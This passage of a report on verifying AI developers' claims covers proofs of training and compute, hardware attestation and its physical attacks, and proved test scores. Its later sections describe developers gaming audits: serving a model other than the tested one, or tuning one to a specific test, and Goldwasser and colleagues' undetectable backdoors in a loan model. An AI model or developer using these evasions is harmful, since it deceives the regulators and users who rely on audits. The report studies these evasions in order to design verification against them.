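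Melissaris and colleagues found a different shortcut for XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees. Their check confirms that every split in every tree is the best one available for the data. It accepts a model exactly when the training procedure would have produced it. The check can run on the trees in parallel, although training builds them one after another.

Neither shortcut works for a language model. Its error has many low points, so a small slope doesn't show that the model is near the best one. The objection about seeds applies fully to language models. Liang and colleagues' zkLLMPoT system also avoids proving the training steps, but it proves only how well a committed model performs on given texts, not how the developer trained it.

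### A design for large training runs

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give an estimate of about 500,000 times the original computation for proving a full training run. At that rate, the proofs for a $100 million run would cost $50 trillion. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a design that they estimate would add only 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model like Llama 3.1 405B. It works as follows:

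1. Before training, the developer publishes the fingerprint of its architecture, data and initial weights described earlier. The architecture file also fixes the random seeds and the order of every addition. The auditor then picks random documents from the committed dataset, and the developer proves one training step on them. This ties the file to a program that really runs on the cluster.
2. At every step of training, the developer hashes six tables of intermediate values per layer, as well as the new weights, and adds the results to a public chain.
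3. A device on the cables between the machines independently hashes the data that they exchange. Without it, the developer could publish a consistent set of hashes for a training run that never happened.
4. When training ends, the auditor signs the last link of the chain and reveals a random seed that it had committed to before training. The seed determines which steps, layers and table entries the developer must prove.
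5. The developer loads the saved weights for each of these steps, repeats the step, and proves that the values match both the chain and the network record.

Each link of the chain is

a<sub>t</sub> = H( a<sub>t−1</sub> ‖ c<sub>t</sub> ‖ n<sub>t</sub> ‖ t )

where c<sub>t</sub> stands for the commitments from step t and n<sub>t</sub> for the network record. Changing one step afterwards would change every later link, including the signed one. The order of events matters here. A developer that knew the seed during training could do all its cheating in steps that the auditor would never ask about.

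Unlike those of earlier systems, the proofs also cover the chips' own 16-bit and 32-bit floating-point operations, so there is no separate integer model. The prover encodes these operations as equations, using about 90 for each multiplication and addition. Sumcheck doesn't work with floating-point rounding, because it adds the numbers in a different order from the chip, so the auditor picks 4,605 random entries of each large product and the developer proves only those. The chance of missing every wrong entry is about 10<sup>−20</sup> if 1% of the entries are wrong, but 63% if 0.01% are wrong.

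A form of sumcheck that tolerates rounding could replace this sampling. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extends such a protocol from single sums to whole layered computations. The verifier accepts results within a small distance of the exact answer and almost always rejects results beyond a larger distance. However, the precision shown to be sufficient grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers, while training chips stay at 16 or 32 bits. The result is theoretical, and this kind of tolerance would again leave a developer some room to cheat.

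Anyone could check the finished proof, which would be about 200 kilobytes. The public would still have to trust the auditor's network record and trust the auditor to keep the seed secret. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues mention that a public source of random numbers could replace the seed, but they don't address collusion between the developer and whoever controls the device on the cables.

### How much of this is measured

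Most of the cost figures are estimates:

| Item | Share of a $100 million run | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making training exactly repeatable | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-weight model on eight chips, then applied to 405 billion weights |
| Hashing during training | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate for a program that is still to be optimised |
| Proofs for the auditor's challenges | About 0.33% | Estimate from assumed proving speeds |
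| Total | About 2–10% | Mostly extrapolation |

The measured slowdown grew with the length of the texts, from 1.6% at 2,048 tokens to 8.2% at 8,192. These figures apply to only one way of dividing a model among chips. Another common way is to split each layer across the chips of one machine, which reduces the communication speed between them by 64% or more when exact repeatability is required. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a custom program to remove most of this loss.

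The 2–10% and Baker and colleagues' factor of 500,000 also cover different work. The 2–10% covers keeping records of the whole run and proving a small part of it. The $326,000 budget for proofs covers 10,000 checks of single operations, 500 of single layers and 100 of six-layer chains, but only ten complete training steps. Proving one complete step would take about seven hours on 1,024 chips and cost about $14,000.

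Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues forecast a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months, or by the middle of 2029. They list thirteen open problems: three about the proofs, two about exact repetition, four about the hardware that observes the run, three about kinds of training that the design leaves out, and one about software to translate ordinary training code into the committed description. The riskiest problem is proving the gradient calculation in native floating point. Nobody has yet done this, even for a model with a million weights, and they say that a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol. Because of this risk, the 36 months is better read as a target than as a prediction.

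Chips occasionally miscalculate without warning, and a run of ten million chip-hours would contain between 100 and 1,000 such errors. One of these errors could cause an honest developer to fail a challenge or give a dishonest developer an excuse for a falsified step.

The design covers only dense models, which use all their weights for every token. For a mixture-of-experts model, the developer would also have to commit to the router's decisions and prove them. For reinforcement learning, it would have to commit to the random seeds used to generate each of the model's answers, and to the rule or model that scores them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest starting with mathematics and programming tasks, where a fixed program can score the answers. The design also excludes training runs spread over several data centres. Many of the largest recent models meet at least one of these exceptions,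 so the design would need extensions to cover the whole training process of a typical current model.

### What a random sample of steps can show

Call a step falsified if its new weights don't follow from the old weights and the declared data. The formula for catching substituted answers also gives the chance that an auditor who challenges random steps finds at least one falsified step. With 300 challenges, the chance is 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95%, if 1% of the steps are falsified, and 1 − 0.9999<sup>300</sup>, or about 3%, if 0.01% are. For a run of 100,000 steps, the chances are:

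| Falsified steps | 300 challenges | 3,000 challenges | 30,000 challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (1%) | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 (0.1%) | 26% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 10 (0.01%) | 3% | 26% | 97% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 3% | 30% |
| Estimated cost of the proofs | $4.2 million | $42 million | $420 million |

The table assumes that a challenge always exposes a falsified step, which is true only if the falsification affects enough table entries. The costs assume that each challenge requires a proof of the complete step. At that price, 300 challenges would add about 4% to the cost of a $100 million run, and 30,000 would cost more than four times as much as the training.

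Storage also limits which steps the auditor can choose to challenge. Each copy of the weights takes 810 gigabytes, so keeping one for each of the 100,000 steps would take 81 petabytes. The developer could keep fewer copies and recompute the rest exactly, or the auditor could challenge each stretch of the run before the developer deletes the records for it. If the values for a challenged step are missing, the auditor has to count that as a failure, as with missing proofs of answers.

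### Proving how much compute a run used

Sampling suits claims about total compute, because a developer would have to cheat on a large scale to change the total much. Under the design, the developer commits in advance to a maximum number of operations. Each step proof adds that step's operations to a running total and shows that the total is still below the maximum.

A developer that wanted to stay below the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations on paper could train a larger model than it declared, use more data or run more steps. A larger model would have weight tables of the wrong shape, or cause too much traffic between machines. The device on the network would count any extra steps. Extra data takes a few challenges to find. If the developer trains on α times the declared amount, a share 1 − 1/α of the steps uses undeclared documents, and Q challenges catch this with probability

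1 − α<sup>−Q</sup>

Seven challenges would catch a doubling of the data with 99% probability, and 49 would do the same for a 10% increase. With 300 challenges, the auditor would have a 95% chance of catching a 1% increase. Each challenge needs to examine only the inputs to a step. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore estimate that an audit limited to compute, which needs only to rule out large excesses, would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

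These proofs cover only the declared run, and a developer can use compute elsewhere. The basic design doesn't establish where the initial weights came from. A developer could train a model with 10<sup>25</sup> operations on an unmonitored cluster, commit to the result as its "initial weights", and then do a second run of the same size under audit. Every proof would be valid, but the true total would be twice the declared one. Proving that a public procedure generated the initial weights from a random seed would close this gap, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list such a proof as a later upgrade. The total would also omit compute spent on reinforcement learning after the audited run. A regulator could rely on the proved figure only if it also knew which other large clusters the developer can use.

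### Proving that no harmful data was used

A claim that a developer trained on no harmful data is much harder to support with a sample, because a few documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, as Donaghy and colleagues noted.

To support the part of its claim about the committed dataset, the developer can run a public classifier on randomly chosen documents and prove the classifier's verdicts without revealing the documents. If the classifier flags none of 10,000 documents, the auditor can be 95% confident that it would flag less than 0.03% of the whole dataset, which could still mean up to 300,000 documents in a dataset of a billion. The developer could prove the verdict on every document, but would need a proof of inference for each one. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer first proves that its committed model came from its committed data, and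 can then answer each new question from auditors with a separate proof. An auditor could use this to search for a kind of document that nobody thought to look for before training.

The rest of the claim is that the developer trained on nothing else. Suppose the developer used undeclared documents in ten of the 100,000 steps. An audit that challenges 300 steps would miss all ten 97% of the time. For a 95% chance of catching at least one, the auditor would have to challenge about 26,000 steps, or a quarter of the run.

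Checking only the inputs, at every step, would be cheaper. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking one operation would cost at most about $12, or at most $1.2 million for the run. But each check only samples the entries of a large batch, so it could easily miss one undeclared document among thousands. The developer could also feed the model only declared documents, then add a change to the weights calculated elsewhere from undeclared ones. The inputs would all be genuine, so only a proof of the complete step could reveal the change.

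Instead of sampling steps, a developer can prove all of them and fold the proofs together, as Kaizen does for small networks. At the $14,000 per step that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate, this would cost $1.4 billion, or 14 times as much as the training. That is far below a factor of 500,000, but their step proofs cover only a sample of the entries in each table, so they could miss a change to a few weights.

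## Hardware attestation

In remote attestation, a program runs in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a part of the chip that isolates the program and its data even from the machine's owner. The chip signs a report of the software it is running. Anyone who trusts the chip and knows what the software does can then trust the results. Attestation slows a well-configured system by about 1% to 13%, because it doesn't require a proof of the arithmetic. A zero-knowledge proof of every training step would take many times as much computation as the training itself.

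### How a phone checks a server

Meta uses attestation for Private Processing, which summarises WhatsApp messages on servers designed so that the company can't read them. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) documents the procedure for servers with AMD processors. In outline, it works like this:

1. AMD puts a unique secret into each processor at manufacture. The processor combines the secret with the version numbers of its firmware (its built-in low-level software) to derive a signing key. Outdated firmware produces a different key, so it can't pass for the current version.
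2. When the server starts, the processor hashes the first layer of software. That layer contains the expected hash of the next one and checks it before going on. Anyone who altered the second layer would therefore have to alter the first as well, which would change the hash that the processor took.
3. The user's phone sends a random number as a challenge.
4. The enclave creates a new pair of encryption keys, one public and one private. The processor signs a report that covers the software hashes, the phone's random number and the new public key.
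5. The phone checks the signature. AMD's root key signs an intermediate key, which signs a certificate for the processor's own key. WhatsApp has AMD's root key built in, so the phone can follow this chain and confirm that the report came from a genuine AMD processor.
6. The phone checks that the software hashes appear in a log kept by another company, Cloudflare. If they do, it encrypts the messages so that only this enclave can read them.

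The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old report. Tying the report to the new key prevents an attacker from forwarding a genuine report from one machine while the phone is talking to another.

A matching hash identifies the software but doesn't show what it does. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls for reproducible builds. The developer publishes the source code and sets up the build so that everyone who compiles it gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Outsiders can then confirm that the hash in the report belongs to the code they have read, and one honest person who gets a different file can expose a substitution. This is hard in practice. The security company Trail of Bits audited Meta's system before its launch and reported in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) that full reproducibility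 was still a challenge there. The processor's firmware is also closed, so nobody outside the chip maker can rebuild it.

The signature supports only the claim that a chip with an AMD-certified key reported this software in reply to this challenge. Whether the server then computed the right answer depends on the software having no serious flaws and on the chip keeping intruders out.

### Adding a graphics chip

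An enclave in an ordinary processor is too slow for large language models, which run on GPUs. Nvidia's H100 and later data-centre chips have a confidential mode, with their own signing keys and measured boot. The enclave on the processor requests a signed report from the GPU and compares it with reference values from Nvidia. If the values match, the two chips set up an encrypted channel; otherwise, Meta's server shuts down. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes this check for both Intel and AMD processors.

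The phone receives only the processor's report and relies on the processor's software to have checked the GPU. A user must therefore trust two chip makers, and a failure of the processor's enclave also makes the GPU's report worthless. Meta says the H100 doesn't encrypt its memory or its links to other H100s, though their speed makes both hard to tap. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips can encrypt the links.

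Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same work on one server with the protection on and off:

| Task on Nvidia B200 chips | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Inference, 229-billion-weight model, four chips | About 1.5% |
| Inference, same model, eight chips | About 3% |
| Inference on one chip, adapted software | Under 1% |
| Inference on one chip, standard software | 35–39% |
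| Training on eight chips | 10–13% |

The arithmetic runs at its usual speed, and the delay comes from encrypted communication. Each command from the processor to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer. In a test that imitated one step of text generation with 181 separate commands, the protected version took 2.41 times as long as the unprotected one. When the software sent the whole step as a single command, it took 1.04 times as long. In training, the slowdown comes entirely from encrypting the traffic between GPUs.

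Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably has a commercial interest in these results. Nvidia reports a similarly low figure for inference, but it sells the chips. Asad and Grunseid also tested only a single machine, whereas a large training run needs constant traffic among hundreds or thousands of machines. These doubts hardly affect the comparison between attestation and mathematical proof, because FlashProve's proofs take about 72 times as much GPU time as the inference itself.

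### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* points out that security researchers generally cannot verify a cloud service's promise not to record certain data. PCC addresses this with a public log of software images. Before a device sends anything, it checks that the server is running only software that Apple has entered in the log. In *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, Apple opened the images for anyone to inspect, provided a virtual environment for running them, and offered rewards for finding flaws.

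If a government secretly ordered Apple to read one person's requests, Apple could write an altered server image. But that person's phone would not send requests to a server running the image unless Apple added it to the log, where researchers could notice it. The log therefore makes it difficult to target one person secretly, provided that somebody examines the entries. This protection also depends on the phone performing the check correctly, and Apple writes the phone's software too.

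In 2026, Drinor Selmanaj, the founder of the security company Sentry, used the virtual environment to find a flaw that broke PCC's privacy guarantees. Apple paid him $150,000 for the discovery (Amir, 2026, *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability*). The flaw was in the code that sets up PCC servers, according to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026). Attestation could not have warned users about it, because the flawed code was exactly the code Apple had published. But an outsider could find the flaw only because Apple had published the images.

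PCC originally ran only on Apple's own chips. In June 2026, Apple extended it to Google Cloud, using Nvidia GPUs, Intel processors and Titan, a security chip that Google designed. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an append-only ledger, which Apple can add to but not rewrite, of every Google machine in the fleet. For the most sensitive components, attestation depends on keys from at least two independent makers, so a compromised maker could not forge a report alone. Apple still decides which software its devices accept. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) explain in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Google and Apple also built open-source software for the host machines.

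The Google Cloud version began as a preview, and Apple phased in its protections over the summer. MacDailyNews' *Apple intros permission popup for AI features sending data to Google Cloud* (2026) reports that Apple's devices ask for consent before sending data to Google Cloud. The servers with Apple chips still run alongside the Google Cloud version, according to InfoQ (2026), and Apple scheduled an updated security guide for later in 2026.

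### Similar services

Google's Private AI Compute runs Gemini models on attested servers with Google's AI chips. The security firm NCC Group reviewed parts of the service in 2025 (*Public Report*, 2025). By September 2026, Google had published a record of its server software and planned to let the service remember earlier conversations, according to Pogorelec's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026). Google would store these memories encrypted, with the keys only on users' devices.

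Meta is extending Private Processing to a chatbot, Incognito Chat, which *The Day the Provider* analyses. *Private AI* (Sun and Guzzo, 2026) describes a comparable design presented by TikTok's engineers. Developers can start from OpenPCC, an open-source framework, to build such a service themselves (InfoQ, 2025).

These companies built the services to protect users' messages, not to show the public which model wrote an answer. Meta, for example, logs the hashes of its models and system prompts but keeps their contents private. A user can confirm that the server loaded a model whose hash is in the log, but not what that model is or how Meta trained it. Outsiders can inspect the programs only if Meta accepts them as eligible researchers.

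Trail of Bits found 28 problems in Meta's system, eight of them serious. Some could have let an attacker run unapproved code inside the enclave while the attestation remained valid. Before launch, Meta fixed 16 of the problems completely and four partly, and left eight minor ones unfixed. Trail of Bits attributes the problems to mistakes in the implementation rather than to the idea of an enclave, but expects other systems to contain similar mistakes. A valid attestation is therefore weak evidence if the system has not been independently audited.

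### Publishing a signed test result

Attestation can also support a claim about a model's test scores. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a system in which a developer and an auditor each send encrypted material to an enclave. The developer supplies the weights, and the auditor supplies the test questions and the program that scores the answers. Neither sees the other's material. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed record in a public log:

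(H(model), H(test program and questions)) → score

When a customer later uses the model, another enclave checks that the weights have the hash in this record and signs a second statement that links the model, the customer's question, the answer and the score. The customer can show this statement to a regulator or a court.

WhatsApp users can't use Meta's attestation to prove to a third party what answer they received. They can export their requests and answers together with the server's attestation reports, but the chip's signature covers the connection's key, not the answer. Both ends of an encrypted connection hold the keys that protect its messages, so a user could have made up the answer afterwards. A third party would need a signature on the answer itself.

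Schnabl and colleagues' design also helps when a developer keeps a model secret and proves that answers came from a rounded version of it. Outsiders can't compare the two versions, but an enclave can do the rounding and sign a statement linking their fingerprints. The statement shows that the rounded model came from the original, but not that it behaves the same way. In the prototype, a 4-bit version of a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the 16-bit version.

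The prototype ran on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud, which made it slow and expensive:

| | Enclave on a processor | Same processor type, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

The enclave roughly doubled the cost, mainly because it needed a larger machine. Using a CPU instead of a GPU multiplied the cost by about 22, so together they multiplied it by 48. Schnabl and colleagues estimated that a version with a confidential GPU would cost about five times as much as ordinary inference. Asad and Grunseid's later measurements suggest this version could cost much less.

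In 2026, Google and several partners tested a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, inside an H100 enclave. Trask and colleagues ran it on private questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, with an expected overhead of less than 5%. Singapore's AI safety institute supplied a second set of questions about harmful content. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the main purpose was to keep the questions out of future training data, since a model that has seen a test can score well without having the skill the test measures.

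Both sides may also want to hide parts of their programs, which makes it harder to check that the programs don't leak data. Trask and colleagues propose letting hidden code call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send anything out of the enclave.

This method is secure only if the cloud company and the chip makers don't collude against a user. In the pilot, Google owned both the model under test and the cloud that hosted the enclave. That was reasonable for a demonstration, but a sceptical public would want someone else to host the enclave.

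### When the suspect owns the machine

In 2025, researchers disclosed three attacks on enclaves: WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. All three require physical access to the server. WireTap and Battering RAM work only on machines with an older type of memory, while TEE.fail also works on current Intel and AMD servers, as SecurityWeek reports. TEE.fail exposed data and secret keys that the enclaves should have protected. It also broke the attestation of Nvidia's GPUs, because that attestation depends on the processor's enclave. The equipment for TEE.fail cost less than $1,000.

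According to The Hacker News (2025), AMD said it had no plans to fix the problem because physical attacks are outside the scope of its product, and Intel also said such attacks were out of scope. The researchers recommended software defences but expected them to be expensive. The Hacker News also reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory.

Many cloud customers can accept this limit because they mostly worry about hackers and dishonest employees, and the cloud company's guards keep both away from the machines. The limit matters more when the public wants to check an AI developer. A developer with its own data centre employs the guards and has unlimited time alone with the machines, so it is well placed to carry out the attack that the chip makers exclude. It may also have a strong motive to cheat.

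A stolen attestation key does more damage than a data leak because whoever holds it can sign any number of reports for software that never ran. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, notes that a valid signature can't be used to tell whether an attacker has taken the key out of the hardware. A chip maker can revoke a stolen key, but only after someone discovers the theft. Until then, the false reports would look normal to a regulator.

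Some companies have adopted partial remedies. Meta logs the identities of the processors it has authorised, so a thief can't impersonate a WhatsApp server with a key from another AMD processor. This protects users from outsiders but doesn't constrain Meta, which chooses and houses the authorised machines. Apple's arrangement with Google separates the roles better, because Apple controls the software and Google has the machines. An AI developer could likewise rent computers from an independent company, and would then need that company's help to attack the hardware. However, large cloud companies are often major investors in the developers they host.

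Governments are harder to constrain. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) assessed 20 ways of overseeing inference and rated none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself.

### Trusting the chip makers

For most commercial purposes, attestation is more practical than mathematical proof. It works with the floating-point model that customers use, at any length of text the model supports. It can cover random token choices, hidden instructions, filters and several models working together, if the attested software controls all of them. An auditor can check an attestation report without reading the customer's conversation. A developer could also run a whole training process, including reinforcement learning, under attestation without first turning each operation into equations.

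In exchange, the public has to trust a few companies. Three American companies, Intel, AMD and Nvidia, supply most of the chips described here. A commenter quoted by InfoQ (2025) objects that a chip maker holds the keys and could share access, willingly or under compulsion. A government with access to the certification keys could create false certificates that every phone would accept. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but a Chinese regulator has an obvious reason to doubt reports that depend on an American company's key, as an American regulator would with reports from Chinese chips. Where a cloud company also makes the attestation hardware, as Amazon does for the system Schnabl and colleagues used, customers lack the protection of having two separate companies involved.

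Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers, so that everyone can rely on the maker they trust. This makes a false result harder to produce but a leak more likely. Suppose the hardware from each of three makers has an independent 10% chance of being compromised. Forging three matching results would require all three to be compromised, which has a 0.1% chance. There is about a 27% chance that at least one is compromised, which is enough to leak the weights or the questions. Public test questions and open weights avoid the risk of a leak, but developers of closed models would have to accept it.

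### Open and jointly inspected chips

Rival governments might trust a chip if its design were public or if their engineers had inspected it together. The firmware is the easiest part to make public. If the chip maker published the source code with a reproducible build, outsiders could check the firmware the same way as the rest of the software. The maker could then publish the circuit design so independent engineers could look for weaknesses and deliberate back doors.

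Publishing a chip's design doesn't show that the factory followed it. An H100 has about 80 billion transistors, and examining them means removing the chip's layers one at a time, which destroys it. Inspectors would have to pick chips at random from the production line, examine some and install the rest under joint guard. As with training steps, a sample of a few hundred would probably reveal widespread alterations but miss a handful of altered chips among 100,000. Even a few could matter, because a single stolen or planted key may be enough to sign any number of false reports.

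Another possibility is to leave the AI chips as they are and attach a much simpler security chip to each machine. Engineers could inspect this chip more thoroughly, and more countries have factories that could make it. But the security chip could report only on what it could observe, so its designers would have to make sure that the AI chip couldn't do hidden work.

Any of these plans would take years. A new chip has to be designed, tested for security and manufactured, and data centres would then have to replace or modify the machines they already own. Chip makers would also have to reveal trade secrets, possibly to competitors. OpenTitan, an open design for a small security chip, is far simpler than a GPU, but it still took more than four years to go from its announcement in 2019 to its first commercial chip. Baker, Kulp and colleagues, who studied how states could verify agreements on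 AI, warn that many of the technologies involved have yet to be built or thoroughly tested.

Joint guarding of existing chips could start sooner. Inspectors from both sides could seal the machines, watch them with cameras and control who enters the building. This would address physical attacks by the owner, but both sides would still have to trust the company that made the chips.

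## What a valid proof leaves unproved about a model

With the methods described so far, a developer can prove which weights produced an answer and, with much more computation, how it trained them. Neither proof shows whether the model is accurate, fair and safe, which is what customers and regulators usually want to know. For a large model, the most a developer can prove about behaviour is that the committed weights got a certain score on certain inputs. The value of that score as evidence depends on who chose the inputs and when.

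### Proving a test score

South and colleagues set out the basic procedure in 2024:

1. The developer translates the model into equations and publishes a fingerprint of the weights.
2. It runs the model on a public set of test questions in the usual way.
3. For each question, it proves that the committed weights give the recorded answer.
4. It publishes the proofs, and anyone can check them and work out the score.

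A customer who later uses the model can ask for a proof that an answer came from weights with the same fingerprint. This prevents what South and colleagues call a Volkswagen scenario, after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran cleaner in tests than on the road. In their example, a vendor adjusts a model for safety, which somewhat reduces its performance. The vendor publishes the safety results and then serves the unadjusted version.

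In 2024, the procedure was practical only for tiny models. One proof for a language model with 250,000 weights took 2,781 seconds, so a multiple-choice test of 1,000 questions would have taken 32 days. At FlashProve's 9.3 seconds per proof, the same test on a 400-billion-weight model would take about 2.6 hours on one H100, if each question fits in the 1,024-token window. Tests in which a model works on a task for hours would not fit in that window. If a test asks the model to write a program, somebody also has to run the program to score it, and a developer that wants to keep the program secret has to prove that run as well.

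The developer must also choose how much to reveal. If it publishes every answer, a competitor could use the answers to train a copy of the model. With one more proof, the developer can hide the answers and publish only the overall score, but that score can conceal a serious fault. Suppose a face recognition model is right for 98% of 900 test faces from one group and 70% of 100 faces from another, for an overall score of 95.2%. Someone could discover the difference between the groups from the individual answers, but not from the proved score alone.

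A developer can prove further test scores for the same weights after release, and South and colleagues suggest that civil liberties organisations could request such tests. They also point out that a developer can train a model to do well on a particular test and then faithfully serve that model. Every proof would be valid, but the model could still be bad at everything else. Faster proofs would not remove this limit, which also applies to test scores signed by an enclave.

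### Choosing the questions after the commitment

zkLLMPoT, the system by Liang and colleagues, makes this kind of cheating harder by fixing the order of events:

1. The auditor announces what it will measure, such as the model's average prediction error, and which results count as a pass.
2. The developer turns the architecture and the measure into a fixed set of equations.
3. The developer commits to the weights.
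4. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them to the developer.
5. The developer runs the committed model on the texts and proves the result.
6. The auditor checks the proof and whether the result is a pass.

If the developer saw the texts before committing, it could train the model on them, commit to that version and prove an excellent score. After it commits, any retrained version has a different fingerprint. The measure and the pass mark also have to be set before the developer knows its results, because otherwise it could ask for a measure on which its model happens to do well.

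The developer still knows what kind of test to expect and can train for it. It can also commit to many versions of a model, have each one tested, and publicise only the best result. If a poor model has a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 such versions will pass. An auditor can prevent this by publishing every commitment and every result. The auditor also needs new texts for each test, because the old ones are part of the public statement and developers can train on them.

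Outsiders can check the proof, but they did not see the auditor choose the texts. A dated public commitment shows them that the weights came first, though they still have to trust that the auditor did not give the developer the texts beforehand. A public lottery could instead draw the texts from a published collection, but then the developer could train on the whole collection.

Liang and colleagues report these figures for texts of 512 tokens on one A100:

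| Model | Committing to the weights (once) | Proving | Checking | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1.1 billion weights | 138 s | 53.2 s | 0.42 s | 17.3 MiB |
| OPT, 1.3 billion | 175 s | 58.8 s | 0.43 s | 17.0 MiB |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 1.3 billion | 171 s | 41.0 s | 0.41 s | 16.9 MiB |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 206 s | 42.4 s | 0.42 s | 19.9 MiB |

Liang and colleagues estimate that proving takes 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, and that committing takes about two minutes per billion weights, or about half an hour for a model of that size. They timed the main operations separately on artificial inputs and added up the results, estimating some times from measurements at other sizes, so a full proof could take longer. An auditor could use the same order of events with FlashProve or any other system that proves inference from committed weights.

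The auditor can also choose other measures. For fairness, Liang and colleagues use the difference in average error between two sets of texts:

v = L(S<sub>0</sub>) − L(S<sub>1</sub>)

If the average error were 2.1 on questions in one dialect and 2.6 on the same questions in another, v would be −0.5. The model predicts the first dialect better, which is a reason to look further, but v doesn't measure whether the model gives speakers of the other dialect worse advice. A safety measure could be the model's error in predicting a refusal after a harmful request. A low error shows that the model assigns refusal a high probability at that point, but it might still comply later in the conversation. Liang and colleagues warn against reading such a certificate as a broader guarantee of safety.

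### Asking about the training data

Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, designed ZkAudit, the system mentioned earlier that combines a proof of training with later questions. The developer takes the training examples in an order that a public source of random numbers determines, and a user can later propose any calculation on the data and the weights. They tried several such audits on small models:

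| Question | Test case | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Does a recommender rank an item suspiciously low? | Film recommender, rank to within 5 percentage points | $0.42 |
| The same question | Rank to within 1 percentage point | $10.59 |
| Does any training image resemble a copyright holder's image? | 1,020 pictures of flowers | $108 |
| How would a change in training have affected the recommendations? | Film recommender, trained twice | $8,456 |

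For comparison, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues put the average cost of a financial audit of a large American company at $13 million. But their image classifiers have only a few million weights, and proving the training of a language model would cost far more.

The copyright audit is useful only because the proof of training ties the model to the committed dataset. An auditor could also search that dataset for test questions to detect one way of gaming a benchmark. However, a search for exact copies would miss questions the developer had reworded.

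The copyright audit might still miss an altered copy of a protected picture. The developer reduces each picture in the dataset to a list of numbers that describe its features and proves that no list is close to the protected picture's, but an altered copy might have quite different numbers. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues also say that ZkAudit does not protect against data poisoning, in which someone puts harmful examples into the dataset. If the examples were there when the developer committed to the data, the training proof would only confirm that the model learned from them.

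### Inputs that the test did not include

Suppose an auditor picks 3,000 dangerous requests at random and the developer proves that its committed model refused all of them. The auditor can then be 95% confident that the model complies with fewer than one in 1,000 requests of this kind. At zkLLMPoT's speed for 13 billion weights, the proofs would take about four and a half days on one A100, which is feasible. But a model within that bound could still comply with nearly 1,000 of every million such requests it received.

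The estimate also applies only to requests like those the auditor picked. People who want to misuse a model try unusual wording, other languages and long conversations until something works, and then share what they found. One reliable way around the refusals could make the failure rate far higher in practice than in the test.

The provider's settings can also differ between the test and normal use. A provider could test a model with hidden instructions to be cautious and then serve the same weights without them. A customer could detect the change only if both proofs also covered the instructions, as they would in Song's system.

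A proof of the whole training procedure would establish where the weights came from, but it would hardly help show how the model behaves, because nobody can reliably predict a large model's behaviour from its training procedure and data. Even developers have to test a new model to find out what it does.

### Backdoors that no test can find

More testing eventually uncovers many ordinary faults, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest developer can create faults that it does not uncover. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The company builds in a backdoor that lets anyone with the secret key get an application approved by making a tiny change to it, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested.

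The paper proves two main results. The first applies to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The company can add a backdoor so that nobody without the key, using realistic computing power, can find even one input on which the altered model and the original disagree. People who have seen some inputs that trigger the backdoor still can't work out how to make new ones. The second result covers two simple learning methods. For these, even people who have all the weights and the training data can't distinguish a model with a backdoor from an honestly trained one.

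Both results rest on standard cryptographic assumptions. The first needs only secure digital signatures, which engineers can build from hash functions like those in FlashProve's commitments, so anyone who trusts such proofs has little reason to doubt this assumption. The second needs other assumptions, and Goldwasser and colleagues did not extend it to language models. It is still unknown whether a developer could hide a backdoor in a large language model from everyone who inspects the weights. The first result is more relevant to the public, who cannot inspect the weights of closed models.

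A proved test score for such a model would be valid but would not reveal the backdoor. Keeping the questions secret until the developer has committed would not help, because the auditor has no practical chance of choosing a question that triggers the backdoor. The bank could train the model a little further to try to destroy the backdoor, but the kind in the first result can survive this. Adding random noise to each application can work, but only if the bank knows roughly how large a change triggers the backdoor.

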